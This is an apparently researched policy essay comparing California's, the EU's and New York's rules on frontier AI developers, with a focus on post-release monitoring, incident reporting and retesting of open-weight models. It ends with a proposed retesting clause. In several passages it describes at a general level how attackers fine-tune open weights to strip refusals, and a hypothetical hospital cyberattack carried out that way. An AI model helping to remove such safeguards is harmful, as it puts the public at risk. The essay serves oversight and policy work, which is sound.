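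A large frontier developer must also publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessments, and "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The Act doesn't prescribe the response, so a company could promise to warn users within a day or describe a committee that will decide what to do.

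A company that fails to comply with its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Even for the smallest company the Act classes as large, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

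An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to another Assembly analysis, a draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. Lawmakers dropped this requirement before passing the bill.

### Does the Act reward vague promises?

Under the Act, a violation of a precise promise is easier to prove than a violation of a vague one, as two promises in Microsoft's framework show. Microsoft promises to repeat its general benchmarks on covered models at least every six months. If it skipped a round, the Attorney General could prove the violation from the test dates. Microsoft also promises to report serious incidents to authorities and affected customers "as appropriate". To prove a violation of that promise, the Attorney General would have to show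 that a report was appropriate, and Microsoft has not written down a standard for deciding that.

The public can't check whether a company has kept either promise, because neither produces reliable public evidence. The Act still makes the precise one enforceable. The Attorney General can obtain company records in a lawsuit, and the Act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Even someone who had read every internal email might not be able to tell whether the company had broken a vague promise.

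A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, since the state could penalise the company for missing any deadline in its framework. The Act limits this a little, because omitting the company's approach to incidents entirely would itself be a violation. The penalties are also small enough that a company might reasonably care more about what customers and governments think of its framework.

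The evidence so far is mixed. In February 2026, soon after the Act took effect, Microsoft dropped its six-month deadline for deeper assessments. Two months later, Meta promised to update its framework every year, although the Act requires only a yearly review and updates "as appropriate". Two companies are too few to show a pattern, and Microsoft attributed its change to emerging industry standards.

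The Act also lets companies drop a promise without anyone's approval. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Meta's change log from April 2026 lists changes without giving reasons, so Meta would have to point to a justification somewhere else.

The Act requires developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models used inside the company, by default every three months. It has no such requirement for models whose weights are already public, so it has the same gap as Meta's framework.

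### Why Europe's open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and large cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

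A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties. The exemption covers only part of Article 53 and doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Openness serves a similar purpose to documentation, since someone who has the weights and a description of the architecture can already learn much of what the documents would contain. But the limit makes sense because openness doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a dangerous model, and it removes some of the ways a developer could respond.

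In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) argues that the exemption rewards Meta for opening Muse Spark Open and keeping Muse Wonder closed. That is true only if the open model is below the systemic-risk level and its licence counts as open source, and both are doubtful. Muse Spark Open would reach that level, 10²⁵ operations, at about 40 trillion training tokens, a fairly ordinary amount for a large model. Meta's licence also restricts how people may use the model.

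Most of the other open models are smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seems to fall just short of the threshold, and Phi-4 seems to fall far short. Gemma 4 31B would have to be trained on about 54 trillion tokens to reach it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### What the European code requires after release

Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, and it contains firmer deadlines than any of the five companies' own documents.

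| What a signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Report a death | 10 days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Send further reports on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
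| Send a final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |
| Update the model report when the case for accepting the risk has weakened materially | "Within a reasonable amount of time" |
| Update the report on its most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions |

The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and in some cases to national authorities. The deadline for a first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is also enough to require a report.

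Signatories must monitor their models after release and consider a list of example methods. Several of these methods don't require logs, such as watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use, paying people who find flaws, and collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. To find serious incidents, signatories must also review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. These requirements are much more specific than Google's promise to monitor "downstream model usage" of Gemma.

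However, under the code, monitoring ends when the developer retires the model from the market. A company that took down its official download after an incident could argue that its duty to monitor had ended, even if thousands of copies were still in use.

**Reassessment.** A signatory must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples include serious incidents involving the model or a similar one, new tools that change what the model can do, and better test methods that suggest the original assessment was wrong. A developer could discover all of these without seeing how anyone had used a downloaded copy.

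The update also involves a full risk assessment, though the company can reuse parts that are still appropriate. For deliberate changes to a model, it has to finish the update and the assessment before making the change available. If opening the weights of a hosted model counts as such a change, a signatory would have to assess the risk before releasing the weights. It might be able to send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

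The six-month rule is less useful for old open models. It covers only a company's most capable models, and the company can skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. The company could argue that a model with fixed weights meets that condition, although new tools can change what the model can do.

If the risks become unacceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". With open weights, they can in practice do this only to the official download.

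The code also requires safety measures to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. One suggested measure is to withhold the weights at first, so that the company can learn from hosted use before deciding whether to publish them. Duties to protect weights from theft end when the weights become public, and they don't apply to a model less capable than an existing open-weight one.

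Companies have to give independent evaluators access to their best model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Publishing the weights can provide access to the released version, but a company may still need to share the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could then test something like the model an attacker would have after removing its refusals.

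### Who signed, and what binds Meta and Nvidia?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in a copy from 1 August 2026, lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, and Nvidia are not listed.

Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act. Article 55 still requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company that hasn't signed has to show by other means that it complies, but it isn't bound by the code's reporting deadlines. Meta seems to have borrowed from the code anyway. Its April 2026 framework requires an update if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy has been materially undermined, which is nearly the same wording as the code's.

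Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. The code itself warns that following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal obligations.

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, which is 3,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

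The fines are for breaking the AI Act, so vague wording in a company's own framework helps it less than in California. The AI Office can judge the company's conduct against the law, using the code as a guide. Words like "appropriate" still leave room for argument, though the code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

The AI Office can download the released version of an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer for access, but it may not have the staff to do this often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

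Outsiders can help by filing complaints. Any person or company may do so, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, which also describes a separate channel for businesses that build on a model and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These channels would be useful if, for example, a researcher showed that a released model was far more dangerous than its developer had reported. But complaints don't solve the problem of companies withholding information. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

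### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 bring it closer to California's law and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of rules and enforcement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version doesn't require outside audits.

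New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law might therefore cover a frontier model if someone runs a downloaded copy on a computer in New York.

Both state laws could face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. No proposal in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December 2026.

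### A hospital attack with a downloaded copy

Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday 1 March 2027 that criminals used an open-weight model to break into a European hospital's network. They had downloaded the model, fine-tuned it to remove its refusals, and run it on their own machines. A patient died because doctors could not open the medical records. The developer reads the article that morning and has good reason to think the model was its own.

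If the developer has signed the code and the model poses systemic risk, it must report the cybersecurity breach to the AI Office by 6 March and the death by 11 March. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer would have to report that by 3 March. The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved, and what the developer has done or plans to do about it. The developer only has to report what it knows. It may know little beyond what was in the newspaper, because it has no logs from the attackers' copy of the model.

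The company would then send further reports at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident. Under the code, resolving an incident means taking corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. With open weights, it isn't clear when a company would have done enough. A reasonable AI Office might accept a new risk assessment, a public warning and changes to the next model.

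In California, the developer would probably not have to report the attack at all, even if the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident fits this case badly:

- A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A cyberattack counts towards that definition only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and here the criminals were directing it.
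- Changing a model's weights counts if the change was unauthorised and led to death or injury. But Apache 2.0 and MIT allow anyone to modify a model. A licence with a use policy, like Meta's, might give the state a better argument.

If the model had instead run the attack by itself and more than 50 patients had died, the developer would have to report the attack to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If the developer found that people were still in imminent danger, it would have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

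The table shows the position for the original attack, in which one patient died.

| Open-weight model | Report to the EU AI Office | Report to California | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk, from a signatory | By 6 March for the breach and 11 March for the death | Probably not required | Possibly a summary of an updated model report |
| With systemic risk, from a company that has not signed | "Without undue delay" | Probably not required | Whatever the company chooses or has promised to publish |
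| Below both laws' thresholds | Not required by the systemic-risk rules | Not required | Whatever the company chooses or has promised to publish |

The 72-hour reporting deadline under New York's RAISE Act would fall on 4 March. But lawmakers have aligned the act with California's law, so the original attack may not count as an incident in New York either.

In Europe, the incident reports would stay confidential. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive information. In California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, with the first report due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Official information about the larger attack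 would therefore probably not appear until January 2028, and it would not name the company.

Meta's own framework might produce an updated report sooner. Under the April 2026 version, Meta must "promptly" update its preparedness report when, for example, a covered model is involved in a major incident. Meta normally publishes these reports, and California's Attorney General could sue if it failed to update one. But the state would first have to show that the promise was still in force and covered the model, and that one death in a hospital attack had materially changed Meta's assessment of catastrophic risk.

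## What have outside reviewers found missing, and what would a stronger clause say?

Two of the broadest comparisons of AI companies' safety practices have no separate score for open-weight models or for retesting a model after release, so a company can score well in both comparisons while promising nothing about downloaded copies. Researchers have made more specific proposals that together cover most of what a stronger clause would need.

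### What the comparisons count

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks, including those of all five companies. It lists which frameworks contain each of nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting a release. The 9 December 2025 version has no separate element for monitoring, incident response or open weights. The closest element is the timing and frequency of evaluations, which can include tests after deployment.

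METR finds this element in the frameworks of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not in Nvidia's. It records only whether a framework addresses the subject, so very different promises count the same. The passage it quotes from Microsoft includes repeating general benchmarks every six months. The passage from Meta is about testing an early version of a model and doesn't mention tests after release.

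In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised to reassess later versions of a model if they had meaningful new capabilities, but only until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. This limit is odd because people keep using downloaded copies long after either happens.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also grades quality. The institute gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. That cutoff is late enough to include Meta's version 2 and Google's version 3.1, but too early for Muse Spark Open. The index does not cover Microsoft or Nvidia.

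| Company | METR: elements present, out of nine | Future of Life Institute: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment | Changes since METR's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 9 | C- | D+ | Version 2 in April 2026; a renamed framework by October |
| Google | 9 | C | C+ | Version 3.1 in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | C+ | Separate governance framework in May 2026; rewrite of the main one reported in August |
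| Microsoft | 9 | Not graded | Not graded | New version in February 2026 |
| Nvidia | 5 | Not graded | Not graded | No newer labelled version |

Several of the institute's 37 indicators cover the period after release, including continuous monitoring, reports of serious incidents to governments, and companies' responses to actual harm. Another covers whether companies prevent fine-tuning from disabling safeguards, which is the closest the index comes to treating open weights separately. But the institute publishes grades only for six broad domains, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within them, so readers can't tell what grade a company would have received for monitoring alone.

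The index partly separates wording from conduct. Its safety framework grade covers published policies, its risk assessment grade covers tests that companies have carried out, and its "current harms" grade largely covers measured results. Meta received a D- for current harms, lower than its framework grade. OpenAI and Google each received a C in that category, close to their other two grades. The institute can't verify what companies report and assumes that official reports are truthful, so even its grades for conduct depend partly on what companies disclose.

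None of the institute's key recommendations to these three companies is about retesting released models, but the institute does ask Google and Meta for audits of their frameworks. Outsiders can't see whether a company has carried out a retest that it never published, but an auditor could check.

An August 2025 study examined how well companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry*, the first seven signatories, which included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had a mean compliance rate of 69%, ranging from 50% to 83%. Nvidia signed later, in a second group. These overall scores don't show whether companies did better before release than after it.

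*Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025, makes the more basic criticism that outsiders cannot verify that companies follow their frameworks or that the frameworks work. One of its examples is Llama 4, which came out before Meta introduced preparedness reports and had no public assessment.

### METR's sample framework

METR has also written a template that companies can copy to comply with the law, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It mostly follows the EU code of practice, including its deadlines for reporting incidents. In the November 2025 version, METR writes that it does not consider the text state of the art and does not recommend it where no regulation requires it.

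Some of its provisions would still improve on what the five companies promise about open weights. Under the August version, a company would have to explain in a report before release why a model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold". A near miss involving the model or a similar one could also require the company to update the report, and each update would have a version number and a dated list of changes.

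A company using METR's sample text would also withhold the weights of any model capable enough to give non-experts expert-level guidance that significantly improves their chances of making chemical or biological weapons.

The retesting schedule is less helpful. The November version follows the EU code's six-month rule, including its exception for unchanged models. A company can also skip the full assessment if it will release a more capable model within a month.

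Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, had a simpler rule in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As METR quotes it, the policy treated six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods as a reason to test an existing model thoroughly again. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of that progress. It has since replaced this version, but the rule would suit open-weight models well because it applies even when the model itself hasn't changed.

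### Proposals for open weights

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems. Their paper doesn't cover incident reporting policies or the withdrawal of dangerous models, so it offers no wording for a clause. Because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a defence can only make removal sufficiently difficult. The paper therefore suggests that a retest should record both whether testers removed the safeguards and how much data, computation and time it took.

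Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before they publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* develops this into a "staged-release playbook". Most models could remain open to everyone, but a developer would give only verified researchers access to the most capable ones, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Some researchers could use the model in a closed environment without handling its weights.

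The same report recommends that national security agencies collect and analyse incidents involving AI. An agency could combine reports from hospitals, banks and the police that no developer would see. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because the first sign of misuse may come from a victim who doesn't know which model the attacker used.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the AI company put some of these ideas into practice when it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, because it does not consider refusals a lasting safeguard for open weights. It found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models could. The post doesn't include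 the scores.

Thinking Machines promises much less about the period after release. It wants to "let each release inform the next" and plans to publish a more detailed framework, including conditions for stopping, but it does not promise to retest Inkling or report incidents. The company notes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, but its post has no procedure for a model that is already public, which better fine-tuning methods could make riskier.

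### A clause made from these parts

None of the five companies has a clause like the following, which combines the most useful parts of these proposals:

> For three years after publishing a model's weights, we will (1) repeat our release tests on those weights every six months, using the best fine-tuning methods and tools then publicly available, and publish the results within 30 days; (2) keep a public log of every report of serious misuse we receive, with the date, the type of harm and our response; (3) run an extra retest within 60 days if any condition listed in the model's release report occurs; and (4) if a retest crosses a threshold in that report, publish the finding and warn the companies we know to be hosting the model. After such a finding, we will not publish a new model's weights until that model has stayed below the threshold in the same tests, after the same fine-tuning.

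**The scheduled retest** is technically feasible because the developer has both the weights and the original tests. Its cost depends on how hard the testers try. Scale AI retrained a Nemotron model for about $186, while OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Even at $1 million each, the six retests would cost $6 million per model. METR's sample framework suggests a cheaper approach. The company would start with automated tests and do more intensive work only if those tests, its monitoring or an incident raised concern. Recruiting skilled testers may be harder than funding the work, especially in biology.

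A retest of unchanged weights would also show how far attackers' methods had advanced. If the model scored much higher than at release, the most likely causes would be better fine-tuning or better tools, which would probably help attackers with other open models too. The most informative tests would be those the model failed at release. For gpt-oss-120b, these include correcting laboratory procedures.

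**The public log** would be easy to publish but harder to define. NIST finds that the field still lacks common terminology for monitoring AI systems after deployment, so two companies could count the same event differently. Companies could use the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, which *Beyond the Binary* mentions as a way to make national systems compatible. Companies also have some experience with public reporting. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on how it has disrupted malicious uses of its systems.

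The log should include reports the company rejected, with a short reason for each rejection. Someone who reported a dangerous modified version of a model could then check whether the report appeared. If the log contained only incidents the company had confirmed, the company could leave out an embarrassing report without anyone outside noticing. Even a complete log would not measure misuse, because most victims would never know which model was involved.

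Naming the conditions that would trigger a new assessment would take very little effort if the company already knows why it considers the release safe. For gpt-oss, whose main weakness was laboratory work, OpenAI could have promised a new assessment if anyone published credible evidence that a modified gpt-oss-120b scored at least 54% on ProtocolQA, the higher of the benchmark's two expert baselines. Anyone with the weights and enough skill could look for that evidence. The promise would also have partly addressed METR's complaint, in its review of gpt-oss, that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability.

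A critic could cheat by training a copy of the model on the test's answers. The condition should therefore require the company to investigate using unpublished questions rather than accept the reported score. A few careless or hostile claims could still take up a lot of testers' time. The company could limit this by requiring people to submit their modified weights and describe their method.

**The effect on the next release** is entirely under the developer's control, but it could cost more than the other three parts combined, because the company might have to delay an important product or keep it closed. The company could try to make the new model safer, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Results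 elsewhere have been mixed, and OpenAI found its own filtering of gpt-oss ineffective. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, so a promise to filter the data better would be weaker than a promise to pass the test.

### Objections and replies

Developers see very little of what people do with downloaded models, so a promise to monitor that use could be impossible to keep. This is a good reason to reject a broad promise to detect misuse, but the clause above requires less. Developers would retest their own copy of the model, the conditions can depend on public evidence, and the log covers only the reports they receive.

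Publishing the conditions might help attackers. A developer that says its model is safe because the model can't correct laboratory procedures is telling them which weakness to work on. But a capable attacker could find that weakness by testing the weights, and OpenAI has already published the test results for gpt-oss. A greater danger is that a published retest would reveal a fine-tuning method that works unusually well. The company could publish the score and withhold the method. It could also delay publication briefly while it warns hosting companies, although the clause should limit that delay. METR's sample framework includes a comparable limit, under which a company can normally delay outside evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

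Another concern is that firm promises would discourage companies from publishing weights at all. That would be a loss, because outsiders use open models to find safety problems. Thinking Machines points out that researchers understand how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. The economic benefits may be large too. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, though it says evidence on open-weight models themselves is limited.

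The best way to reduce this drawback is to apply the clause only where the risk justifies it. A company could retest the most capable model in each open family and exempt smaller ones if it publishes its reasons. Meta, which can afford to train a model with 816 billion parameters, should be able to pay for six rounds of biological testing, but a university that releases a modest research model should not have to. Some deterrence would remain even for large companies, especially in California, where breaking a precise promise about a covered model can lead to a penalty.

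The hardest objection to answer is that if one company withholds a model, attackers may download a similar one from a rival. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released only as a closed model and flagged as possibly able to help with weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek's open R1 model then outperformed it on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but the result shows how quickly a rival can weaken the effect of one company's caution. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some of them made their promises depend on competitors.

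This objection applies mainly to the fourth part of the clause. Retests and incident reports remain useful when rivals publish similar models, because hospitals, software companies and governments can use them to prepare for what any of those models might do. For the fourth part, the company could allow itself an exception if an equally dangerous model is already available, provided it publishes the comparison. To guard against the gradual rise in risk that Wallace and colleagues warn about, it should also compare its model with what attackers could do at a fixed date, as OpenAI's framework does for biological risk.
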